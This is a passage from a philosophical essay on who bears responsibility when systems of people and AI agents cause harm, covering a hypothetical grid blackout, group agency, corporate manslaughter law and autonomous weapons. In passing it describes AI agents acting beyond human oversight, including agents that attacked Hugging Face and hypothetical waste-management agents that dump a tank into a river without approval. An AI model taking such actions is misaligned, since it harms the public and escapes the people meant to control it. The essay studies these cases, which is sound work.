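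| Ship's owner | Left salt on the cameras | To inspect and maintain them | Possible, including criminal | Plausible, since the danger was foreseeable |
| Ship's manufacturer | Judged the AI system safe to install | To supply a safe ship | Yes, in the lawsuit they imagine | Plausible, if it could have foreseen how serious the system's limits were |
| AI system | Failed to recognise the other ship | Only an assigned task | None | None |

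The operator was the last person in control, so she is the most likely to become a moral crumple zone, yet she seems the least to blame. The law may not correct this kind of mistake. Porter and colleagues note that a claimant may be tempted to sue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because the software's failure is much harder to trace to anyone. A court could then single out a party that is partly to blame, but for reasons that have little to do with how much blame it deserves.

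The case is easier than the blackout because Porter and colleagues included an obvious fault. If the cameras had been clean and the system had still failed to recognise a ship at an odd angle, the owner would no longer be at fault. The manufacturer's responsibility would depend on how many such errors it may accept in a system that can never recognise everything, which Porter and colleagues leave open. They also say that responsibility must trace back to people or institutions unless we allow that it can "simply evaporate". Someone who thinks no one is responsible for the blackout would reply that there was no responsibility to begin with.

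### Do small faults have to add up to the harm?

Even when several people are at fault, their faults may seem too small for the harm that resulted. Suppose each of the three electricity companies meant to compare records with the others but put it off until after the winter. Each is slightly to blame, but if the blackout killed forty people, even the three faults together seem minor compared with the deaths. Da Silva's example of the AI tool built in a garage raises the same worry. We can call this the shortfall objection: sharing the blame may make the responsibility gap smaller without closing it.

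Blame might instead multiply when people share it. *Who Is Responsible* describes the view that everyone who joins in stoning a person to death is fully responsible for the murder. On this view, if a million people knowingly kill someone together by each dropping a grain of sand, each is guilty of murder, since otherwise the crime "disappears from accounting". This is plausible for people who know that they are killing someone, but it does not help with the companies. Even if we called each company fully responsible for the deaths, in Kiener's sense, how much blame it deserved would still depend on how badly it had behaved.

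It seems better to ask why blame should match harm at all. Suppose a farmer forgets to latch a gate one evening. A cow wanders onto a railway line, a train hits it and derails, and forty people die. The farmer was only a little careless, and nobody else did anything wrong. We do not conclude that we have overlooked somebody who deserves the rest of the blame. Which train came along and how full it was affected the number of deaths but not the farmer's fault, which depended on what he knew and how easily he could have latched the gate. So blame can fall short of harm with only one person and no AI, and it is not clear that anything is missing.

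Some faults are more serious than they look. If the farmer knew that the line was a few metres away and that cows had got on to it before, forgetting the gate would be a serious fault. People who run an electricity grid know that many lives depend on it, so it may be quite bad of them to put off a simple check.

Compensation, unlike blame, has to add up to the full harm. If the families have lost ten million pounds and each of the three companies pays one million, they are still seven million short. Courts can deal with this through joint and several liability, which makes each defendant liable for the whole of a harm that cannot be divided.

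### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, assume that responsibility has to add up, and claim to prove that it sometimes cannot. Their theorem concerns mixed systems, which they call human-agent collectives. For each type of outcome we give every party, human or AI, a share of responsibility. They argue that a legitimate way of doing this must satisfy four axioms:

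1. **Attributability.** Only a party whose action changes the probability of the outcome can have a share.
2. **Foreseeability Bound.** A party's share cannot be greater than the probability of the outcome, given what the party does and what it knows when it acts.
3. **Non-Vacuity.** At least one party's share must reach some minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *Epistemic* autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of its human supervisor's. *Executive* autonomy is how often the agent acts outside what the supervisor would approve. *Evaluative* autonomy is how far its goals differ from the supervisor's, and *social* autonomy is roughly how much of its communication with others it starts itself. Only the first two affect the theorem. Epistemic autonomy is

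$$\alpha^E = 1-\frac{I(B_a;B_h)}{H(B_a)}$$

where $H(B_a)$ is the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs and $I(B_a;B_h)$ is how much of that uncertainty we could remove by learning the supervisor's beliefs. Executive autonomy, $\alpha^X$, is 1 minus the probability that the agent does something the supervisor would approve. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two.

The theorem applies only if people and AI agents form a feedback loop, in which each member influences the next and the last influences the first. In the paper's hospital example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic program. The diagnostic program's autonomy is 0.30 × 0.85, or 0.255, and the treatment program's is 0.25 × 0.70, or 0.175. The lowest autonomy among the AI agents in such loops, written $\hat\Lambda$, is therefore 0.175 here.

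If $\hat\Lambda$ is greater than

$$1-\frac{1}{|C_{min}|}$$

then, according to the theorem, no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. $C_{min}$ is the smallest loop that contains both a person and an AI agent, and $|C_{min}|$ is the number of its members, counting people and AI agents together. The hospital loop has three members, so its threshold is about 0.667, and 0.175 is well below it.

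The proof has three steps.

1. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of the loop respond to one another. By Attributability, only those members can have shares of responsibility for them.
2. To foresee such an outcome, a member has to predict an AI agent that partly acts on its own, using information the member lacks. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can therefore give the outcome a probability above $1-\hat\Lambda$. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can be greater than that either.
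3. So the shares add up to at most $|C_{min}|\times(1-\hat\Lambda)$. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when $\hat\Lambda$ is above the threshold.

Non-Vacuity plays no part in this. The table shows the result for small loops, including what happens when $\hat\Lambda$ is 0.7.

| Members of the smallest loop | Threshold | Highest possible total at 0.7 | Responsibility left over at 0.7 |
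|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.2 | none |

Smaller loops have lower thresholds, so more systems exceed them. Tibebu and Shemtaga say the opposite at one point, but their advice to avoid small loops fits the figures.

They also generated 3,000 imaginary systems at random, each with five people and five AI agents. They report that some responsibility was left over in every system above its threshold, except those without a mixed loop, and in no system below it. But they calculated the remainder as $1-|C_{min}|\times(1-\hat\Lambda)$, which is positive exactly when $\hat\Lambda$ is above the threshold, so the result could hardly have been different. They acknowledge that the experiments test only the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

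For the most densely connected systems above the threshold, the reported average of 0.28 left over is also puzzling. Nearly every AI agent in these systems would belong to a loop with a person, so all five would need autonomy above 0.5 to exceed even the lowest threshold. If the autonomy scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, as Tibebu and Shemtaga describe, this should happen about once in 12,000 systems, and they seem to have generated only a thousand of this kind.

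### Problems with the theorem

The theorem does not cover the blackout, because all nine agents reacted to the same signal and no operator was part of a feedback loop with them during that minute. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did respond to one another, but mostly without any people in the loop. Responsibility for the blackout is hard to divide even on Tibebu and Shemtaga's own axioms, although they say we can always divide responsibility when there is no mixed loop, however autonomous the agents are. If all nine agents were certain to disconnect on the signal, no company alone could have changed the probability of a blackout, so by Attributability nobody can have a share of the responsibility. They cite the NESS test in support of this axiom, but their measure of causal effect is closer to the but-for test.

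The Foreseeability Bound is also a poor measure of what someone could foresee. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun fires and the stranger dies. The man knew the probability of this was one in six, so by this axiom he can have at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody else can have the rest. The axioms conflict here even though the case involves no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such results only by assuming that, below the threshold, the parties' probabilities add up to at least 1.

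Two steps of the proof are doubtful. The first is that an outsider's action does not change the rules by which the loop's members respond to one another. But it can change what they respond to. For example, a hospital manager who tells the doctor to discharge patients sooner affects the outcome from outside the loop. The second is that the members cannot expect any particular outcome with much confidence, because they have little information about what an autonomous agent will do. But people can be confident of an outcome with little information. We can be almost certain that it is not snowing in the Sahara without knowing anything about today's weather, and if a loop nearly always produces the same outcome, its members can expect it without knowing how the AI agent reasons. The second step is weakest for a loop of two, because the only AI agent in it has no other AI agent to predict, so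 the threshold of 0.5 has less support than the others.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also give shares to AI agents, although on the majority view present AI agents cannot deserve blame. In a loop of one doctor and two AI agents with $\hat\Lambda$ at 0.5, which is below the threshold, the shares can supposedly add up to 1. But the doctor's share cannot exceed 0.5, so at least half of the responsibility must go to the AI agents. If only people can have shares, a loop with one person violates Completeness as soon as its AI agents have any autonomy.

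Even if we repaired the proof, Completeness would remain the most contentious assumption. It rules out responsibility gaps from the start, so anyone who believes in them would reject it. Kiener and Zimmerman would reject it for the opposite reason, because two assassins who are each fully responsible have shares that add up to 2.

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness by appealing to a principle of Roman law that every harm one can sue over has a defendant, but that principle is only about legal liability. They also argue that unassigned responsibility is hard to tell from a failure to find the responsible people, but this is only a reason to investigate properly. Finally, they cite joint and several liability, which makes each defendant liable for the whole harm and so doesn't divide liability into shares.

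They do consider requiring the shares to add up only to some smaller number, $\gamma$. The threshold is then $1-\gamma/|C_{min}|$, so requiring only half of the responsibility to be assigned in a loop of three raises it from 0.667 to 0.833. But someone who accepts that nobody may be responsible would set $\gamma$ to 0, making the threshold 1, which no system can exceed.

### What each option gives up

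The axioms are still useful for comparing the ways we might respond to a catastrophe. Tibebu and Shemtaga say we have to give up Attributability and the Foreseeability Bound, or Non-Vacuity and Completeness, or a high level of autonomy. The two options Lyreskog and colleagues describe fit this scheme, and so do the alternatives.

| Option | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Blame one person for everything | The Foreseeability Bound, and also Attributability if her actions made no difference |
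| Hold no one responsible | Completeness and Non-Vacuity |
| Give several people shares, within the limits of what each could foresee | Completeness |
| Hold each of several people fully responsible | Completeness, because the total is more than 1, and usually the Foreseeability Bound |
| Make the AI agents less autonomous | None of the axioms, according to Tibebu and Shemtaga |

We could also try to keep Completeness by assigning the remainder to a group agent, if there is one. But the example of the farmer and his gate suggests that we have little reason to keep Completeness for blame. It matters more for compensation, since the families should not have to bear part of the cost. For compensation, we can drop the Foreseeability Bound, as strict liability does. So even if the four axioms conflict, it is not clear that any one kind of responsibility has to satisfy them all.

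## Holding the whole group responsible as an agent

If the members of a group deserve less blame than a harm seems to call for, the group itself might deserve some. R.S. Downie objected that only individuals make moral decisions. But in *Group Responsibility* (2019), List builds on earlier work with Philip Pettit to argue that an organised group can reach a decision that none of its members supports.

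### A decision no director supports

List's example is a court with three judges, but the same thing can happen on a company's board. Suppose one of the electricity companies in the grid case has a rule that its AI agents may disconnect equipment only if the agents are reliable, an operator could overrule them in time, and the grid could cope with a mistake. Each of its three directors thinks one condition fails, but they disagree about which.

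| | Are the agents reliable? | Could an operator overrule them in time? | Could the grid cope with a mistake? | Should they have the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the conditions one at a time and then applies the rule, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the company gives its agents a power that every director thinks they should not have. If the board instead votes directly on whether to grant the power, it refuses, even though a majority thinks each condition is met.

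According to List, when a group votes on several logically connected questions, following the majority on each one can make the group's views inconsistent. So to stay consistent, the group must sometimes depart from what most of its members think.

The example shows that a company's decision can differ from every director's opinion, but it doesn't show that the directors are blameless. Each of them thought the arrangement was unsafe, and any of them could have said so when they saw what the votes would lead to. List accepts that someone who did not vote for a decision may still bear some responsibility for it.

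### When a group is fit for blame

Something can have goals and act on them without being a candidate for blame. On List's definition even a thermostat is an agent of a simple kind, because it registers the temperature, has a target, and turns the heating on or off to reach it. For an agent to be "fit to be held responsible", a phrase he takes from Pettit, it must meet three further conditions:

1. It can make judgements about whether its choices are right or wrong, and can be guided by them.
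2. It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or could reasonably get it.
3. It has enough freedom and control over its choices.

List thinks a well-organised company can meet all three conditions. A safety committee with the power to stop a project, for example, would help it meet the first. The third is the hardest to meet, but if a board considered a safer plan and rejected it, we can reasonably say the company could have acted otherwise.

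The second condition could matter for emergent failures. Suppose one engineer at a company knows that its agents disconnect when they receive a certain signal. Another, in a different department, knows that the neighbouring companies bought the same agents. Neither has any reason to suspect a danger, so perhaps neither is at fault. But the company has both facts and could have put them together. If it had no procedure for doing so, its ignorance may be culpable even though no engineer's is.

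Anthony Quinton dismissed talk of a group's beliefs as a metaphor for what its members believe. List replies that social scientists need it. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and if our best explanations need group agents, we have some reason to think that group agents exist. This is a reasonable argument that groups can have goals, but it doesn't show that they can make moral judgements, since a firm that only maximised profit would make none. The argument also works better for some companies than for others. Giubilini and Levy report Angelo Corlett's view that companies rarely act as agents in practice, because what they do usually comes from the wishes of a few powerful people. His view is more plausible for a company dominated by one founder than for a large company with several committees.

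List avoids arguing that groups must be responsible because it would be bad if nobody were. He imagines a stampede in a town centre, caused by an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians, where the pedestrians, the police and the local government all did nothing wrong. Nobody is responsible for the injuries, and wanting someone to be responsible does not turn the pedestrians into a responsible agent.

### Why the three tests do not apply

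A company that meets List's conditions can be to blame even if it fails all three tests that Lyreskog and colleagues describe. Suppose a paint company knowingly poisons a river. The company would be to blame even if a night cleaner paid by an agency didn't know that she worked for the company, the laboratory staff intended only to make paint, and an accountant on leave that month contributed nothing.

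This makes group agency the strongest challenge to the claim that collective responsibility fails for mixed systems. Someone who accepts the three tests can argue about what counts as awareness or contribution, but the usual argument for blaming companies doesn't rely on the tests. If that argument succeeds, blaming the group itself is an option besides blaming one person or no one.

Giubilini and Levy would deny that this is *collective* responsibility. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a company can be to blame, but they count this as individual responsibility on a larger scale. A chief executive could make the paint company release its waste just by signing a form, so the company can act without its members acting together. By contrast, two people can carry a table together only if both take part. On this view, the company's blame does not depend on its being made up of many people,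 so it is not collective.

They may be right about the word, but that does little to support the argument. Giubilini and Levy say that whether we should blame or punish groups does not seem to depend on whether the responsibility is collective in their sense. If a company counts as an individual, it is still true that either some individual is responsible or no one is. But the next step in the argument is that it is difficult to find an individual whom we can fairly blame. That would have to be true of companies too, and Lyreskog and colleagues give no reason to think it is.

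### The Zeebrugge ferry

English law once made it very hard to convict a large company of manslaughter. In 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep, and the officer who should have made sure they were closed did not. The captain had no warning light on the bridge. Captains had asked the company for such lights, but managers on shore had not taken the request seriously.

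In 1990 prosecutors tried the ferry company, by then called P&O European Ferries, and seven people for manslaughter. The judge ruled that a company could commit manslaughter, so List is not quite right that the disaster left no one to hold responsible because the company did not count as a possible bearer of responsibility. But to convict the company, the prosecution had to prove that at least one person senior enough to count as its controlling mind was personally guilty. It was not allowed to add together the smaller faults of several people. The prosecution could not prove this, so the judge stopped the trial and directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the seven people. Prosecutors dropped the case against the other two.

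This rule favoured large companies. In 1994 an English court convicted a company of manslaughter for the first time, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip at sea. The company was small, and its managing director was so closely involved that the jury could convict both him and the company. In a large company, the people at the top are usually further from the accident, and many others share the decisions that led to it.

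Parliament replaced the rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is now guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care, meaning its conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect. The jury may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure. Prosecutors no longer need to find one person who is guilty of manslaughter, but they must show that the way senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of the breach.

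The Act is much closer to List's view than the old rule was. If the board in the table had given its agents a dangerous power, a jury could consider how the board reached the decision without having to find one director who wanted it. But the Act still requires the failure to lie partly with those who run the organisation, and AI agents may one day hold some of those roles.

### When AI agents fill the roles

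Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, considers a future Boeing in which AI agents do much of the work of mechanics, managers and inspectors. He thinks today's Boeing can be culpable because it understands moral matters through its members, much as it builds planes through them. Its staff can see that cutting corners is wrong, and the company can act on this by hiring more experienced inspectors. On the majority view, present AI agents have no such understanding.

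The company would keep its moral grasp if it replaced some staff with AI agents, because the remaining people could still provide it. But Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could apply its moral grasp to that act. A mixed group can do this only if people play a suitable part in producing the act.

Suppose the paint company now has AI agents manage its waste. The agents calculate that emptying a tank into the river would be cheaper, so they check the plan among themselves and open the valve. The company still employs people who know that poisoning a river is wrong, but they work in the canteen and the payroll office and don't hear about it until the next day. On Storrs-Fox's view, the company would not be culpable for emptying the tank. It could have been if the agents had needed a manager's approval and she had given it.

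A company would not necessarily escape blame by removing people from its decisions. People at the paint company chose to let AI agents control the valve without supervision, and the company could be culpable for that choice, just as a driver who knows he may have a seizure is responsible for setting out. Likewise, nobody at the electricity companies took part in the disconnections that evening, but people had decided to give the agents the power to disconnect and how to test them. It would be harder to blame a company if AI agents also took over those earlier decisions, so that nobody there had chosen how much to delegate or to whom.

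In this essay Storrs-Fox leaves open exactly which roles people must fill. Requiring a person to approve every act could be too strict, since the grid agents have to react within seconds, while requiring only that a person founded the company could be too lax. He does think regulators should care how companies arrange these roles. He also thinks we will often have reason to require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups, because then at least a group could answer for what they do. List similarly proposes that powerful organisations in general should have to show they are fit to be held responsible before they can get a licence. If the ferry company was not fit, he says, it should never have had permission to run a ferry.

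### The left-handed members

A mixed group of humans and AI agents may be the only group agent there is, in which case we can't leave out the AI agents and blame the human members as a group agent of their own. Storrs-Fox compares the human members to the left-handed members of a university. The left-handed members probably don't form a group agent, because they have no goals or way of acting together apart from the university's. If AI agents replaced all the right-handed members, that alone would not make the left-handed ones a group agent.

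This is convincing when the people are scattered through the organisation, but less so when they all sit on the board, because a board has its own meetings, votes and minutes, and could be a group agent within the larger one. As long as AI agents do most of the work and people mainly supervise it, we may be able to blame the supervisors as a group. Storrs-Fox can accept this, since he claims only that many possible mixed groups contain no separate human group.

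Individual members can also be to blame. List says that people may be responsible for what they knowingly and voluntarily did in carrying out or authorising a group's decision, or in designing the organisation that made it. At an electricity company, these people might be a manager, a director and whoever drew up the testing procedure. But List sees no reason why their responsibility should always add up to the company's.

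### Could the AI agents be responsible too?

Storrs-Fox's worry depends on AI agents having no moral understanding of their own. List sees no conceptual barrier to a sophisticated future robot meeting his three conditions. If a mixed group's AI members met them, the group would not need people to supply its moral understanding, and the AI members might deserve some of the blame.

List's view is awkward for anyone who wants to blame companies but never machines. Véliz and Sparrow rule out blaming machines because machines feel nothing. List thinks companies feel nothing either, but he would still punish them with fines or restrictions on what they may do. It is not obvious why these would count as punishing a company but not a machine.

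One answer is that a company has people in it. Its managers can feel guilty about what it did, and its owners lose money when a court fines it. *Intelligent Machines, Collectives, and Moral Responsibility* gives a different version of this answer. It holds that artificial agents have an excuse because their designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind their choices, which makes them like a person who has been secretly manipulated. Companies are artificial too, but the paper makes an exception for them because what a company does depends on people.

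Both answers suggest that a company becomes less fit for blame as AI agents replace its people, which is close to Storrs-Fox's conclusion. The argument about designers is weaker, since parents and teachers also shape a child's beliefs and desires, and we still blame her for what she does as an adult. The paper itself allows that designers might one day set a machine's aims so loosely that we could hold the machine responsible.

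List, by contrast, thinks a company can have AI agents inside it without being any less of an agent. He compares a group's members to the parts of a body. If an artificial device took over the work of my cerebellum, which helps control movement, my actions would still be mine, even if the device were an agent in its own right. But if other devices replaced the parts of my brain that I use to tell right from wrong, it would matter a great deal how well they did that job. The comparison shows that a company could still be an agent with AI members, but not that it would still be fit for blame.

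### Autonomous weapons

Writers on autonomous weapons have debated whether collective responsibility can fill the gap that Sparrow describes. Isaac Taylor examined several models of collective responsibility and found them of limited use. Some do not apply to the cases in which militaries and others use AI, and others identify a kind of responsibility that would not remove the problems caused by having nobody responsible. For example, if a dead man's relatives want to know who decided to kill him and why, it may not help them much to hear that a ministry was collectively responsible.

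Wood (2024) replied that, despite talk of "autonomous" weapons, in almost every case one or more people are plainly responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. He is probably right about the decision to deploy it, but holding them responsible for everything that follows seems to go too far. A careful officer may be no more to blame for a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen than a careful driver is for a burst tyre. Taylor called his answer to Wood *Responsibility for What?*, and much of the disagreement does seem to be about what the people who deploy a weapon are responsible for.

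Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, is more hopeful, but he changes what it takes to be responsible. He asks which institutions could fairly assign responsibility, rather than starting with what each person deserves. He imagines a drone that clears a room and uses radar data to decide, in a fraction of a second, that someone inside is an enemy fighter. Its commander could not have checked this in time, so it would be unfair to make her bear all the responsibility. Smith adds that such drones will shape what soldiers can see and do, and that only institutions can assure civilians that someone will answer for abuses.

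He then separates the ways we hold people accountable. The manufacturer might have to compensate the victims and the commander might lose a promotion, while others face prosecution or public criticism. To find a fair arrangement, we should ask what rules we would choose if we did not know whether we would be the general, the contractor or the young lieutenant who has to decide whether to use the drone. Because we could turn out to be the lieutenant or the general, we would reject both rules that make lieutenants bear all the responsibility and rules that excuse them entirely.

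Smith's approach is useful for sharing out burdens, and it reaches people whom a court martial would miss, such as defence consultants. He has seen simulations they use to test tactics, which indirectly affect what equipment officers get, and the simulations contained no civilians. But his approach closes the gap partly by definition. If a person is responsible whenever a fair institution says so, a commander who did nothing wrong can be responsible. Someone who thinks blame depends on fault will say the original gap remains.

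Niël Conradie (2023) argues that an autonomous weapon will normally act as part of a larger military collective, and that we can hold this collective responsible and then distribute the resulting burdens among its members. He thinks this closes at least some of the gaps in responsibility. The approach should work best in armed forces, which usually have a clear chain of command with one state at the top.

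### Three companies and no single agent

Each of the grid's three electricity companies is a group agent, but unlike an army, the three have no common procedure for making decisions, so on List's account they do not form a fourth group agent.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a looser standard, which a group can meet even if nobody organised it. A group counts as a collective agent when we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. One of the paper's examples is a learning program with two parts. The "critic" tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the "actor" chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims directly at the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that does. The standard excludes goals that every outcome satisfies equally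 well, because we could attribute such a goal to anything and it wouldn't help us predict behaviour.

The nine grid agents do not seem to pass even this test. If they formed one agent that wanted a blackout, we would expect it to cause one whenever it could, but they stayed connected until the signal arrived. A goal of protecting equipment would predict what they did, but nine separate agents with that goal would have done the same. Even if the nine had formed a collective agent, it would have had no human members, so on Storrs-Fox's view it would have had no moral grasp and could not have been to blame.

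That leaves three companies, each of which might be to blame for its own part. Group agency lets us blame a single electricity company for failing to put together what its engineers knew. But the facts that would have revealed the danger to the grid were spread across three companies, and no single agent had all of them. Group agency therefore helps much more when one company ran all the agents, as OpenAI did in the attack on Hugging Face.

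Each company, like each operator, can also say that the power would have failed even if that company had kept its own agents connected. This could matter in court, because under the 2007 Act the prosecution would have to prove that a particular company's failures caused the deaths, and English criminal courts normally start with the but-for test. Even outside court, each company's blame would depend on whether it should have compared records with the others. If none of them should have, the blackout is like List's stampede, with the three companies in place of the pedestrians.

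## Responsibility without blame

Nobody is to blame for List's stampede, but somebody still has to treat the injured and decide whether to widen the street. Some writers think that when a mixed system fails, tasks like these matter more than blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people who work with swarms of machines in emergencies, lists four things that may be missing when nobody seems responsible: someone we can fairly blame, someone who can explain the system's decision to others, a public body that explains it to citizens, and someone who was aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. Filling one of these gaps may leave the others open.

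### What one party owes another

The remedy that Lyreskog and colleagues propose is relational responsibility, which always holds between two parties. They define a backward-looking and a forward-looking kind:

- P is backward-looking responsible to Q for something if it is fitting for Q to hold P responsible for it.
- P is forward-looking responsible to Q for something if P owes it to Q to see to it.

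The idea comes from health care, where people often make hard decisions together with relatives and doctors. Whoever owes a responsibility can also be among those it is owed to. An electricity company, for example, owes a stable grid to everyone who uses it, including itself.

Lyreskog and colleagues prioritise forward-looking responsibility for two reasons. First, the relational approach aims to build good relationships, and they think blame is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Second, they say people normally analyse systems to improve them. The second reason is weak, since an inquiry can analyse a system to find out who was careless.

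They do not work through an example, but we can guess what the approach would require for the grid. The companies would owe one another their test records and a warning before changing how their agents respond to a signal. They would owe their customers a joint test. Each company would owe its operator the authority to phone the other control rooms, and each operator would owe the others a report of anything odd. These duties suit the grid well because the danger came from how the companies' agents interacted, and a company could look after its own equipment perfectly without noticing that danger.

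The paper doesn't explain how to work out who owes what to whom. It also lacks the discussion of the approach's strengths and weaknesses promised in its abstract.

A widow might be glad that the companies now test their agents together, but it is too late for her husband, and she probably wasn't seeking a better relationship with her electricity supplier. If she asks whether a company wronged him, the backward-looking definition doesn't give her an answer, because it makes the company responsible to her only if it is fitting for her to hold it responsible, and whether it is fitting is what she wanted to know. Relational responsibility is therefore a good guide to what the companies should do next, but it does not settle whether to blame one person or no one for the blackout.

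But it could make the next case easier. Once the companies have accepted a duty to share their records, a company that stops sharing them will be at fault if another blackout follows.

### Does blame get in the way?

Gogoshin (2024) argues in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that blame often prevents improvement, and reports two examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota's managers used to fire assembly-line workers for mistakes, so the workers hid small problems until they became big ones. The company then began to treat a reported problem as useful information about the factory, and its cars became known for few defects. Air traffic controllers' error rate fell sharply after a similar change.

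These are before-and-after stories, and other things may also have changed, but the explanation is plausible. In one version of the grid case, an operator deleted a record to protect his bonus. He would have had less reason to delete it if his company had promised that nobody would lose money by reporting a fault. The company could make that promise and still punish people who hide faults, so the examples support being lenient about honest mistakes more than they support giving up blame.

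### Floridi's faultless responsibility

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, is interested in harms that arise from acts that are harmless in themselves. Suppose Alice means to do one thing and Bob means to do another, and their acts combine to cause a disaster. It does not follow that either of them meant to cause it. Floridi thinks this is why an ethics that focuses on intentions overlooks such cases. He suggests that we start with whoever or whatever suffered the harm, and then follow five steps:

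1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Trace the network of agents that caused it.
3. Hold every agent in the network equally and fully responsible, unless there is a reason to make an exception.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat these steps until the outcome is acceptable.

For the blackout, the network would include the three companies and their operators. It would also include the AI agents if they can learn from their interactions, because Floridi counts artificial agents that do. Each member of the network would be fully responsible unless it could show that it took no part. The companies would then change their agents' settings, and the process would repeat if another blackout happened.

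Floridi takes the idea from how engineers train neural networks. They compare the network's output with the output they want, then work backwards and adjust the connections that produced it. But the analogy is a poor argument for *equal* responsibility, since the method adjusts each connection according to how much it affects the error. Training also involves many errors, which we can't allow on a grid where errors kill people.

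Floridi answers the second problem by arguing that people may prevent the harm the first time if they all know the rule, all know that the others know it, and so on, because they then have a reason to restrain themselves and one another. The electricity companies did not know that their agents could cause a blackout, so they would not have feared this one. But if each company had known that it would be fully responsible for anything the nine agents did together, it would have had a good reason to ask the others about their agents.

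He gives two examples from Dutch law. Cyclists may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins two others, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation. On a certain river, boats may moor three abreast but not four. In 1931 the court held only the fourth boat responsible, because it was much harder for the other three to move.

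An electricity company can change its agents' settings fairly easily, so it is more like a cyclist than a moored boat. But when one of three cyclists riding abreast drops back, the other two are within the law, whereas if one of the three companies had changed its settings, the other two would still have caused the blackout. The grid is more like four cyclists riding abreast, where two have to drop back. This makes it a little harder to hold each company fully responsible, though any of them could at least have contacted the others.

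### Fairness to minor contributors

Now suppose a hospital also had a single AI agent connected to the grid, and the agent disconnected along with the other nine. By default, Floridi's scheme makes the hospital as responsible as a company with three agents, and the hospital can't claim that it took no part.

Floridi allows exceptions and suggests that we could sometimes hold agents responsible in proportion to their ability to avoid the outcome. This seems better than his default rule. The proportional standard would normally excuse the hospital, which could have done very little. But if one of its engineers had noticed the danger and said nothing, the hospital could have prevented the blackout by sending a letter, and its small contribution would not excuse it.

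Floridi accepts that it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for what they did not intend. He replies that life is sometimes tragic in this way, and that in other cases people will know the rule in advance. Knowing the rule makes holding them responsible fairer, but it does not make them guilty. If a teacher announces that the whole class will stay behind whenever somebody throws paper, the pupils who throw nothing have had fair warning but have done nothing wrong.

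It is also unclear whether his scheme involves blame. He describes the agents who caused an outcome as "morally answerable (blameable/praisable)" for it, but later says that the purpose is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. If the scheme does involve blame, blaming all three is even more unfair than blaming one innocent operator. If it does not, being "fully responsible" means something like having to help put things right. We can reasonably ask that of all three companies, but we still would not know whether any of them deserves blame.

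Holding everyone fully responsible may also make careful people too cautious. Floridi admits that careful cyclists might stop riding in pairs, while reckless ones might rely on the others to drop back. Similarly, the most careful electricity company might switch off its agents even if they prevent fires. He suggests offsetting this with incentives to take reasonable risks, much as insurance encourages businesses to take them.

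BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm* reports that the philosopher Hyungrae Noh draws on theories like Floridi's. Noh argues that people and AI agents share a duty to address harms that nobody foresaw. If an AI agent is not a moral agent, it can't owe it to anyone to report faults, even if an engineer has given it that task. People then have the duty to make sure faults are reported.

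### Taking responsibility

In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) describes a father whose teenage daughter commits an armed robbery. He was a good parent and is not to blame, but he apologises to the victims and offers to help with their bills, saying that he must "take responsibility". Taking responsibility can mean accepting fault, taking on new obligations, or fulfilling existing ones. The father would be mistaken to accept fault, but if he reacted just as a stranger would, most of us would think something was wrong with him.

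David Enoch explains this by saying that the father is not responsible at first, but has a duty to *make* himself responsible by taking on obligations such as apologising. Goetze thinks this adds an unnecessary step in cases like the father's. If the father did nothing, we would criticise him for not helping rather than for failing to take on an obligation to help.

Enoch defends the extra step of taking responsibility with a version of Williams's lorry driver in which the child survives and the driver ought to visit the hospital several times. Enoch argues that a driver who never visits has refused to take responsibility, while one who visits only once has taken it but not lived up to it. Goetze replies that the first driver simply neglects all his obligations and the second neglects some. Goetze seems right, but the injured child could expect visits on either view.

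What someone has to do depends on their *moral entanglement*, Goetze's term for how closely a person's identity and agency are connected to what happened. An emigrant with few remaining ties to her country may owe nothing for the wars it fights. Someone with a slightly stronger connection may have to take on obligations, and someone with an even stronger one, like the father, already has them. If he had told his daughter to commit the robbery, he would share the blame.

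*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for the systems they develop, even when they are not to blame for the harm those systems cause. If a small child pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap at dinner, we expect his parents to apologise and help clean up, not just to scold him as someone at the next table might. Goetze sees it as an advantage that the argument relies on a norm we already accept instead of inventing a new one for machines.

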